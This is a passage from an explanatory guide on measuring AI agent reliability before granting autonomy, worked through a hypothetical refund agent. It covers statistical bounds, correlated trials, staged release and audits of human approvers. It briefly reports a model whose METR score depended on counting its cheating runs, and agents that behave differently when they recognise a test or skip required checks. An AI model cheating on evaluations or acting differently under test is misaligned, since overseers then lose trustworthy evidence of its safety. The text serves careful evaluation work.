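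In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2, and the question demands 4. An average score would not show this weakness. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account for general readers, reports that one model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

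To make predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program on the ratings and each model's past results. Its AUROC, averaged across 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones, was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would score 0.5, no better than guessing. Another program, which used a numerical summary of each question's wording, fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.48 on new benchmarks. Predictions based on demands therefore worsened much less when conditions changed than predictions based on wording.

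The predictions still got worse, and the drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a lack of varied and very difficult questions in their collection. Most of the questions also had little in common with an agent's work, which involves using tools in a situation that changes as the agent acts.

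Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the idea to programming agents. They estimate one ability for the language model, *θₘ*, another for the scaffold, *θₛ*, and a difficulty for each task, *βⱼ*. The chance of success is then:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

If the two abilities are 1.5 and 0.5, the agent has a 73% chance on a task with a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 3. The method estimates a new task's difficulty from its description, the existing code, the tests and a known solution. Its predictions significantly beat simple averages, including on benchmarks kept out of the training data. But it can't predict anything for an agent whose model or scaffold is missing from the earlier results. It couldn't have made predictions for the refund agent's new model on 12 October unless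 somebody had already tested that model. The difficulty estimate also uses a known solution, which a live refund request doesn't have.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the same difficulty level can mean different things in different fields. To make the levels comparable, it estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

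A retailer could make its own version by having staff rate each refund request on how many documents the agent has to reconcile, whether the customer's story conflicts with the courier's record, and how much the decision depends on judging honesty. If the agent got nearly all the low-rated requests right in the test but struggled with the others, the retailer would know to send higher-rated requests to staff. The ratings would also show whether December's requests are harder than May's within the same category. They couldn't show how the agent handles requests harder than any in the test.

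### Noticing an unfamiliar case

Out-of-distribution detection software measures how much a new case differs from the cases seen before, and refers the case to a person if the difference is too large. It does not predict whether the agent will succeed.

Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, give a simple version for a robot that looks for people in a building. Software turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar lists. It then finds the distance *d* from the current scene to the nearest one the robot has already seen, and converts this into a probability that the surroundings are known:

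$$P(\text{known}) = e^{-d^2/S^2}$$

The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to set *S* so that the probability is 50% for two scenes separated by the average nearest-neighbour distance, such as a park and a forest. At half that distance the probability is 84%, and at twice the distance it is 6%.

The robot asks a person for help if the probability is too low. Otherwise, it uses what people told it about similar surroundings. In the demonstration, a person said that the robot could find people in corridors, where they stood in plain view. The robot then entered a laboratory, didn't recognise it and asked again. The person said the robot was not competent there, because desks and chairs hid people. On its second trip, the robot told the two places apart without help. A place can therefore be familiar to the robot and still be one where it is known to fail. The demonstration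 covered one route through one building, and the paper reports no error rates.

For the refund agent, the software could compare each new message and order record with those in the test. However well the retailer tuned it, it would miss some changes. When the return policy changes, the requests look the same and only the right answer is different. A fraudster can make a false claim look familiar by copying the wording of honest customers. Software that examines requests one at a time also can't detect that there are 2,000 of them. It would have missed the problem with the dark traffic signals in San Francisco for the same reason, because a Waymo car could cross each one individually.

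The detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag requests that are unfamiliar but harmless. Messages about Christmas jumpers may look nothing like the May cases, although the agent would decide them well. Suppose 100 of 2,000 requests in a day are of a kind nobody tested, and the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Staff receive 80 unfamiliar requests and 95 ordinary ones, and the agent decides the remaining 20 unfamiliar ones alone. A stricter threshold would catch more of those 20 but also send staff more requests that the agent could have handled.

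The retailer can measure these rates before December by leaving one tested kind of case, such as cross-border returns, out of the detector's reference set and counting how many of those cases the detector flags. The result might not hold for cases that are stranger or look more like ordinary returns. If the retailer can name the condition in advance, such as a foreign postcode or a queue of more than 100 referrals, a fixed rule can detect it instead.

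## How much test evidence a claim needs

A test can use the right configuration under the right conditions and still be too small to support the claim. In May the refund agent got eight of 400 cases wrong (invented, like all the refund figures). That is an error rate of 2%, within the 3% the retailer's floor allows, but the agent's true error rate could be higher than 2%. How much higher depends mostly on the number of cases tested.

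### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each case wrong, and one result has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 5% error rate would get through 59 cases without a mistake only 4.8% of the time. If an agent does get all 59 right, either its error rate is below 5% or it has had a piece of luck that comes less than one time in 20. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

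$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. It is one-sided because the reviewer only needs to know whether the error rate is too high. The number of clean trials grows quickly as the claim gets stricter:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of trials, so 300 clean trials support an error rate below about 1%.

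The retailer's other floor allows no overpayments, and no number of trials can establish a rate of zero. If the agent never overpaid in 400 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 15 overpayments a day at 2,000 daily requests. Even after 2,995 cases without an overpayment, the rate could still be as high as two a day. A software rule that blocks any payment above the order total is a better way to meet this floor than a longer test.

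### When the agent makes some mistakes

If the agent makes *k* mistakes in *n* trials, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of making *k* mistakes or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For eight mistakes in 400, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3.6%. The May test therefore never supported the 3% floor, even for the old model and May's mix of cases. The two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, runs from 0.9% to 3.9%.

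The agent could have made at most six mistakes in 400 cases and still supported the floor. Supporting it takes 99 cases with no mistakes, 157 with one, 208 with two, and about 480 with eight.

Srivastava would call the May result "unresolved". In his framework, a test supports a claim about a rate only if the upper bound on that rate is at or below a threshold fixed before the test. An unresolved claim hasn't failed, because the true rate may well be 2%, but nobody may treat it as safe.

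The number of cases the retailer should plan to test depends on the agent's true error rate. If that rate is 1%, about 300 cases give an 80% chance of supporting the 3% floor. If it is 2%, the same chance requires roughly 1,600 cases. An agent only slightly better than its floor therefore needs a large test, and improving the agent may cost less than testing it more.

The retailer set its floor in advance so that the result couldn't influence it. For the same reason, it should decide in advance how many cases to test and what happens after a failed test. An agent with an error rate of exactly 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 99 cases without an error. If the retailer tries up to five fresh sets of 99 and reports only an error-free one, the agent's chance of appearing to pass rises to 22%.

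### Trials that count for less than one

These calculations treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. Running one case 100 times provides less evidence than running 100 different cases, because an agent that misreads a case once will probably misread it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tests of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. A system had the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

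Shared templates cause the same problem. Suppose the retailer's staff wrote the 400 May cases from 80 templates, and changed only names, dates and amounts to get five cases from each. If *m* is the number of cases per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template, the effective number of trials is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The retailer effectively has 400 independent trials if there is no correlation, and only 80, one for each template, if the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.5 it has about 133, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3.6% to about 5.4%. The retailer could estimate the correlation from its results, but only very roughly, because there were just eight mistakes. Counting each template once is the cautious choice. METR takes a middle course by weighting each task in a family of similar tasks by one over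 the square root of the family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as three.

Mistakes can also share a cause unrelated to how the cases were written. If the returns database shows the wrong deadline for an afternoon, the agent may mishandle every request that depends on that deadline. A test that runs 400 cases in one afternoon samples the cases well, but it provides only one sample of whether such faults occur.

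In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use records of Californian test cars dropping out of autonomous mode to show how much clustering can matter. Waymo's monthly counts of these dropouts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

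Dependence matters just as much if the retailer adds a second agent to check the first. Srivastava gives an example of two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, multiplying the rates shows that both fail together 2% of the time. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates as if failures were independent, and cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

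Some statisticians build the dependence into the calculation. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a separate probability that a run fails when the previous one did. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept that independence is at best an approximation, but study a different problem, records that count failures without noting their type. They find such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The retailer should therefore log wrong refusals and wrong payments separately from the start.

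### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A customer who returns eight items in one parcel needs eight correct decisions. If the agent has a 90% chance on each, and the decisions are independent, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time:

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

At 98% per decision the figure is 85%.

Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts at a single task. Pass@*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts, independently, has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works. The refund agent can't discard wrong payments in the same way, so its owner needs pass^*k*.

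The retailer has to measure pass^*k* directly because it can't be calculated from the average. An agent that always gets the same 90% of cases right has a pass^8 of 90%, not 43%. Pan and colleagues also recommend checking that each run left the stored records correct and caused no side effects.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, reports the fullest measurements so far. The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The group scored the models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

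Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. They handled technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to a harmless rewording of their instructions.

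On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. The retailer should take that result seriously because the tasks are almost the same as its agent's job. The group concludes that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

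The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. It sets the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make them look more consistent than they are in use. Five runs per task is a small sample. An agent whose true success rate is 50% should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it would average 0.2 by chance.

### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and above

METR's time horizons can be calculated for any success rate, not just 50%. If *p*(*t*) is an AI system's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, its 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) falls to 80%. METR originally fitted this curve to each system's results:

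$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *α* reflects the system's ability, and *β* is how much the log of its odds of success drops each time the task doubles in length.

A system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. That horizon is reasonable for comparing models because tests can locate the curve most precisely there, but no retailer would let software issue refunds with that failure rate. At the 80% horizon, the system still fails one time in five. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. If the same curve continued to the 97% that the refund floor requires, the horizon would be about four minutes.

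That four-minute figure is shaky because it depends on the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve that predicted held-out results better. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, even though some take people ten times as long. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

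A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR-style horizons to mathematical puzzles, treats them as summaries that depend on the tasks and on the people who set the baseline, rather than as constants of the model. The retailer can't turn a published horizon into an error rate for refunds, so it has to test refunds, with enough cases for a 3% floor.

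### What counts as a success

METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted the same runs as successes. The higher estimate is far beyond the longest tasks in METR's set, which take people about 30 hours.

The refund agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that in 14 of its 392 correct May cases, the agent paid the right amount but skipped an identity check that the policy requires. If skipping the check counts as an error, the agent made 22 errors, and its error rate was 5.5% instead of 2%. The retailer should write down which shortcuts count as errors before the test, and search the logs for them afterwards.

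The answer key may be wrong too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' accuracy considerably and made them look better calibrated, since the faulty key had marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong. A retailer that rechecks its own key should review a sample of the passes as well as all eight failures, because corrections to the failures alone can only raise the score.

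Contamination inflates a score when the agent has seen the answers. A provider may have trained the model on a published benchmark, an agent with web access may look the answers up, or the refund agent's memory may contain notes from an earlier run of the same cases. To check for this, the retailer can write new cases of similar difficulty and compare the agent's scores on the two sets. If the agent gets 99% of the May cases right but 94% of the new ones, only the second figure is much use for predicting its performance in December.

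An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Customers called "Test User 17" and orders that all arrived in the same minute would reveal the test. The retailer can reduce this risk by building cases from real past requests, with personal details replaced. It can also run the same requests once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the agent behaves differently, the retailer has reason to distrust the test score, but the agent may have recognised the test even if its behaviour doesn't change.

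### Counting older evidence at a discount

New tests cost money, and the retailer already has 340 ordinary domestic returns from May, of which the old model got three wrong. Srivastava's register would give this result no weight, because it depends critically on a model that has since changed. Some reviewers would still count it for something, since the task and most of the tools are the same. One way is to choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and multiply both the old trials and the old errors by it:

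$$n = n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}} \qquad k = k_{\text{new}} + w\,k_{\text{old}}$$

At a weight of 0.3, the May cases add 102 trials and 0.9 errors. Suppose the new model has handled 160 fresh ordinary returns and got two wrong, and the retailer wants to claim an error rate of no more than 3% on ordinary returns alone. The exact bound extends to fractional errors, so the retailer can see how the answer moves with the weight:

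| Weight on May | Trials | Errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 194 | 2.3 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 228 | 2.6 | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 262 | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 330 | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 500 | 5 | 2.1% |

The claim fails at a weight of 0.2 and passes at 0.3, and the data don't favour either weight, so whoever chooses the weight decides the result. That person should understand what changed in October, have nothing to gain from approval, and write the weight down before anyone sees the new results. The reviewer should also see the whole table. If the claim passes only when the May results are counted, the simplest remedy is to run more new cases. With another 50 cases and no more mistakes, the retailer would have two errors in 210 and wouldn't need the May results.

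The same method works for evidence from related conditions. The retailer might count each case from its January sale, another busy period, as a fraction of a December case.

Discounting old results reduces their influence, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that the new model is worse. If the new model had got six of the 160 cases wrong, its observed error rate would be 3.75%. Adding the discounted May cases would lower the combined rate to 2.6%, even though all the evidence about the model now running puts its error rate above 3%. The retailer should compare the old and new rates first, and drop the old results if the rates clearly differ.

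*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes a related objection about engineering in general. Old data often describe a changed system poorly, only expert judgement can estimate the effect of the change, and uncertainty about that effect often outweighs the old data. Simply adding the old results makes the estimate look more certain than it is. For machine learning, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, arguing that data from earlier versions are unlikely to be usable because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what a change left unaffected. Both are good reasons to give old results little weight after a change of model.

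### "It has worked so far"

Some industrial standards accept an existing component's service record as evidence for using it in a new system. Safety engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions for such an argument from the statistics of rare, independent failures. The component must have operated in an environment typical of its new use. It must be the same component, and a bug fix usually makes it a different one. Its users must have been able to observe its failures, and must have recorded every failure and all operating time.

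Their main example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused a guidance subsystem that had, by their count, worked without error on 116 Ariane 4 missions. Treated as 116 clean trials, that record supports a failure rate below about 2.6% on Ariane 4's flight path. Engineers cut back on testing because of the good record. But Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the software to convert, and its first flight failed in 1996.

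Schäbe and Braband also discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They estimate from rough assumptions that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without trouble before the first incident. A standard they cite requires 300,000 hours for its lowest safety level. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice, so it could easily go unnoticed during long ordinary use.

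A manager who says the refund agent has been fine since May is making a proven-in-use argument, but it meets none of the conditions. The model changed in October, requests will be different in December, and the record of failures is incomplete because customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible error rates before the test, and updates it with the results. The reviewer can use the prior to account for other evidence, such as a careful design. But few people can honestly state a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the details they make up can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the reviewer states only beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

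Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The reviewer states a confidence *θ* that the error rate is at or below an ambitious target *ε*. After *n* trials without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below the required limit *p* is:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

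If the refund agent's limit is 3% and its target is 1%, a reviewer who is already 90% confident that it meets the target needs 37 clean cases to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit. A reviewer who starts at 50% confidence needs 145, and one who starts at 10% needs 252. The method can therefore require more or less testing than the ordinary calculation, which ignores prior beliefs and gave 99. A reviewer who claims 90% confidence at the start should have to justify that figure.

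The basic method assumes a constant failure rate, so, like a proven-in-use argument, it requires an unchanged system in stable conditions. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a new version of a car, or the same car in a new city, by asking how confident the reviewer is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough, given strong prior confidence in its design, to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the reviewer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no test miles of its own to support the same claim. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million death-free miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

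In the 80% case, a favourable belief and a long clean record seem, paradoxically, to make matters worse, because the reviewer had strong grounds for trusting the old design but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse. Beyond a certain point, extra miles on the old version even raise the amount of test evidence required, since a better record for the old version leaves more room for the new one to fall short of it.

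Few retailers could justify even 80% confidence that a replacement model is no worse at refunds, because they didn't build it and the provider may not disclose what changed. The retailer doesn't have to defend that figure if it tests the new model from scratch, and its 2,000 requests a day provide enough cases to do so.

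## Supervised trials and tests across several regimes

Testing the new model from scratch means deciding where the cases come from and how much the agent may do with them. The retailer can gather evidence in five ways before it lets the agent pay refunds alone:

| Method | What it shows | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | How the agent would have decided last December's requests | What has changed since, or how customers would have answered the agent | Settling the right answers |
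| Sandbox | Whether the agent uses its tools properly, even when they fail | How real customers behave | Building practice systems |
| Shadow running | How the agent decides today's real requests | What would happen next, because nobody carries out its decisions | Staff still do all the work, and someone compares the results |
| Approval before each action | How customers and systems respond to approved decisions | What the agent would do unchecked | Staff time on every request |
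| Live action on a small, capped share | What happens when the agent acts alone | Rare failures and problems of full volume | Real mistakes, up to the cap |

Replaying past cases is the easiest way to test the agent on the right season. The retailer must remove anything staff added after the decision, such as the warehouse's note on a returned coat, because the agent won't have that information in December. A replayed conversation stops being realistic once the agent asks a question that staff didn't ask. A sandbox can respond to the agent's questions, and it lets the retailer deliberately make the payment system time out.

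Shadow running uses current customers and current frauds, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the agent's actions. If the agent proposes refusing a claim and staff pay it, the retailer learns that they disagreed, but not whether the customer would have accepted the refusal, appealed or sent better evidence. Fraudsters also can't adapt to the agent, because they have never dealt with it.

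Paper trading, in which no money changes hands, has the same problem. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, which gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention. Trading with real money exposed the models to fees, execution conditions and counterparties that paper trading can't reproduce. It also exposed them to adverse selection, where the people most eager to trade are those who know something the agent doesn't. A refund agent could face adverse selection too, if people with false claims hear that it pays easily.

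Approving each refund before payment gives the retailer real responses while a person stays in control, but at a minute each, 2,000 approvals take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. Letting the agent decide a small share of live requests, with a cap on each refund, needs less supervision. If it handles 5% of requests and can pay no more than £30 on each, it decides 100 a day and can lose at most £3,000 a day. The retailer should choose these requests by lottery, because staff who pick them may pick easy ones. An agent with a 2% error rate is likely to need 1,600 cases, which take 16 days to collect. Problems caused by volume may also go unnoticed, because staff receive about two referrals a day instead of 40.

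A staged release uses these methods in order. The agent usually starts with replay and a sandbox, moves on to shadow running and approval, and then takes a share of live work that grows from perhaps 5% to 20% and then 50%. The retailer needs a rule for each step.

### Widening autonomy one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules under which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The refund agent could then pay refunds for ordinary returns alone while only drafting decisions on damaged goods. Each skill is in one of four states. At Pre-L0, the agent observes people at work and produces nothing. At L0, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1, it prepares real actions, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. At L2, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

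The first promotion needs only a person's permission after a period of observation. Later ones also depend on the correction rate *ρ*, the share of outputs in a window *W* that a person had to correct:

$$\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3}) \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(W_t) \leq \tau$$

The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier, and no higher than a fixed limit *τ*. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion. The software demotes the agent automatically when the correction rate passes another limit or the cases look too unfamiliar, and the agent must qualify again and get fresh permission to return to its earlier state. This asymmetry suits refunds, where too much caution does less harm than too little.

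Read literally, the first condition blocks some of the best agents. An agent with no corrections three windows ago can't improve on zero, and one with a steady 1% correction rate will pass only by luck. The second condition can let weak agents through when windows are short. If each window has 50 outputs and the limit is 3%, an agent can have one correction and still pass. An agent with a true error rate of 5% then has a 28% chance of passing in any one window, and about an 80% chance of passing in at least one of five. The retailer should use longer windows and count the failed ones too.

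Weber and Taneja haven't tested their promotion rules, and no skill moved between states in their pilot. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote professional advice, and another scored it from 0 to 1 on six qualities. Giving the first model structured guidance on an expert's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell only slightly on a new topic, to 0.930, but the score for offering a clear next step was 0.770. A different way of generating answers raised that score to 0.905 and restored the average. The pilot illustrates how a high average can hide a low score on one quality, though the paper gives no confidence intervals.

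AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a similar design built from the company's own products. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. Software then scores its last 50 actions from 0 to 100. To enter the top tier, an agent needs a score of at least 96 throughout the window, and it keeps the tier until the score falls to 91. This gap stops a borderline agent from switching repeatedly between tiers. An agent that breaches the separate safety floor is demoted immediately. AWS reports no results. Even 50 faultless actions can rule out only error rates above about 6%, so the window is too short to check a 3% floor.

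*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) tested such gates on six agents for personnel and compliance work, using invented data. Software checked the scores, and a person had to sign off before an agent could enter production. Agents built on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the minimum of 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations, so they stayed out of production. The trial was tiny, with 15 single questions and nine conversations, but it shows why the test for a skill has to include the form in which the work arrives. The first round of checks also recorded a pass for an agent that scored 0.80 for correctness, although the stated minimum was 0.90, so a reviewer should confirm that the software applies the written thresholds.

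### Competence-aware systems

A single skill can still be too broad a unit for autonomy. A delivery robot, for example, may be able to open some doors but not others. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns a level of autonomy for each action in each situation. The four levels are that a person does the job, the robot asks first, the robot acts while a person watches, or the robot acts alone. An "autonomy profile" lists the levels allowed in each situation, and the robot must get a person's permission before trying one that isn't listed.

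The robot uses approvals, refusals and takeovers to learn to predict how the person will respond. It then chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, including the person's time. The paper defines competence as the level the robot would choose if its predictions were perfect:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s,(a,l);\lambda^{H})$$

Here *q* is the expected cost of taking action *a* at level *l* in situation *s*, and the superscripted *λ* describes how the person actually responds. The lower level is better if people take over so often that watching the robot has a higher expected cost than opening the door for it.

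The researchers tested this on a simulated campus with crossings and doors and averaged the results of ten trials. On a fixed route, the robot asked permission for 46% of its actions on the first delivery. By the 150th, it had stopped asking. It did 87.5% of the actions alone and left the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses from the simulated person. With random routes it took about 375, and by the 450th delivery the robot was choosing the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation on campus.

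A simulation in which a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle gave similar results. The researchers didn't count approvals given with an oncoming vehicle at one distance towards approval at another. Similarly, the retailer could choose not to count approvals of £20 refunds towards letting the agent pay £150 refunds on its own.

In these experiments, "best" means best given what the person allows. Basich and colleagues stress that they define competence as a property of the robot and the person together. An overcautious person keeps a capable robot at a low level of autonomy, and an overconfident person may let a robot act alone where it fails. The mathematical guarantee also depends on the person answering consistently. The results show that software can learn a person's limits from a few hundred responses, but not that those limits are right.

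Inconsistent answers from a person can be useful evidence that a robot's model is missing something. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot at first registers only whether a door is open or closed, while the person also considers its size and whether it needs a push or a pull. The person's approvals therefore look random to the robot. An improved version searches its other sensor data for features that explain the pattern and adds them to its model. On random routes, this version came to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere, while the standard version hardly improved. But on a fixed route, it never discovered that visibility mattered at crossings, because the route had only one crossing.

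If staff approve half of the refund agent's proposals on damaged goods, the retailer should look for what distinguishes the approved proposals from the rejected ones, such as whether the customer sent a photograph. A trial in which every courier scan arrived on time can't show whether late scans matter.

### Approval logs as evidence

The designs above all use people's corrections or approvals as evidence about the agent. But a 99% approval rate may come from a good agent or from an approver who clicks without reading. If the agent gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and the approver catches a share *c* of those and never rejects a correct one, the rejection rate is:

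$$r = e \times c$$

A 1% rejection rate could equally mean that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the approver catches every mistake, or that the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the approver catches one mistake in ten.

Hsu and colleagues would look at how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen names exactly what the action will affect. Average times can mislead, so the retailer should compare times for easy and hard cases. An approver who spends four seconds on both a plain return and a disputed £140 claim with two pages of messages hasn't read the claim. Edits show that someone is reading, but the log should separate changes to the greeting from changes to the amount. A falling edit rate may mean that the agent is improving or that the staff are getting tired.

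Planting errors directly measures the catch rate, the share of an agent's mistakes that staff catch. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but materially wrong proposal and intercepting it before it takes effect. Suppose staff reject 12 of 1,000 real proposals and catch 20 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 40%, so the agent probably made about 30 mistakes, an error rate of about 3% rather than the 1.2% in the log. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could be from 26% to 55%, which puts the number of mistakes between about 22 and 45. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 12 rejections.

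If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate will be too high and the agent will look better than it is. The retailer can make the planted errors realistic by copying mistakes the agent has already made.

AWS also recommends planting cases, but to test the agent. Software sends it a made-up request and compares the tools it uses with a known correct sequence. This doesn't test the staff who approve the agent's proposals, although in this scheme their rejections limit its safety score. If they reject 30% of proposals, the score can't exceed 70, but if they approve everything, the limit disappears. The retailer therefore needs to test the agent with planted requests and the staff with planted errors. During shadow running, it can avoid part of the problem by having staff decide each request before they see the agent's proposal.

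### Holding out a whole regime

A trial in one season is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in others. The retailer can check for differences by dividing its records into regimes, such as ordinary weeks, the January sale, Black Friday week and December. It should label these before seeing any results, using dates, daily volume or something else that doesn't depend on the agent's performance. Otherwise, someone who finds a bad week can call it exceptional and leave it out.

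If staff used past cases to write the agent's instructions or set its referral rules, the retailer should also hold out one regime at a time. For example, staff adjust the agent using every regime except the January sale, test it on the January sale, then repeat with another regime left out. A random selection of test cases wouldn't test how the agent handles an unfamiliar regime, because staff would already have adjusted it to cases from every regime. The report should give the worst result as well as the average. An agent with error rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 7% in four regimes has an average of 3%, less than half its error rate in the fourth.

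The number of regimes is a sample size in its own right. If error rates vary between regimes with a standard deviation *σ*, and the retailer tests *m* cases in each of *R* regimes, the standard error of the average is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rm}}$$

With an average error rate *p* of 3%, a *σ* of two percentage points and 300 cases in each of four regimes, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. Testing 3,000 cases in each of the four regimes reduces it only to 1.0, while testing 300 in each of eight regimes reduces it to 0.8. Even if the agent passes in all four regimes, it could still fail in up to 53% of similar regimes, according to the calculation for clean trials.

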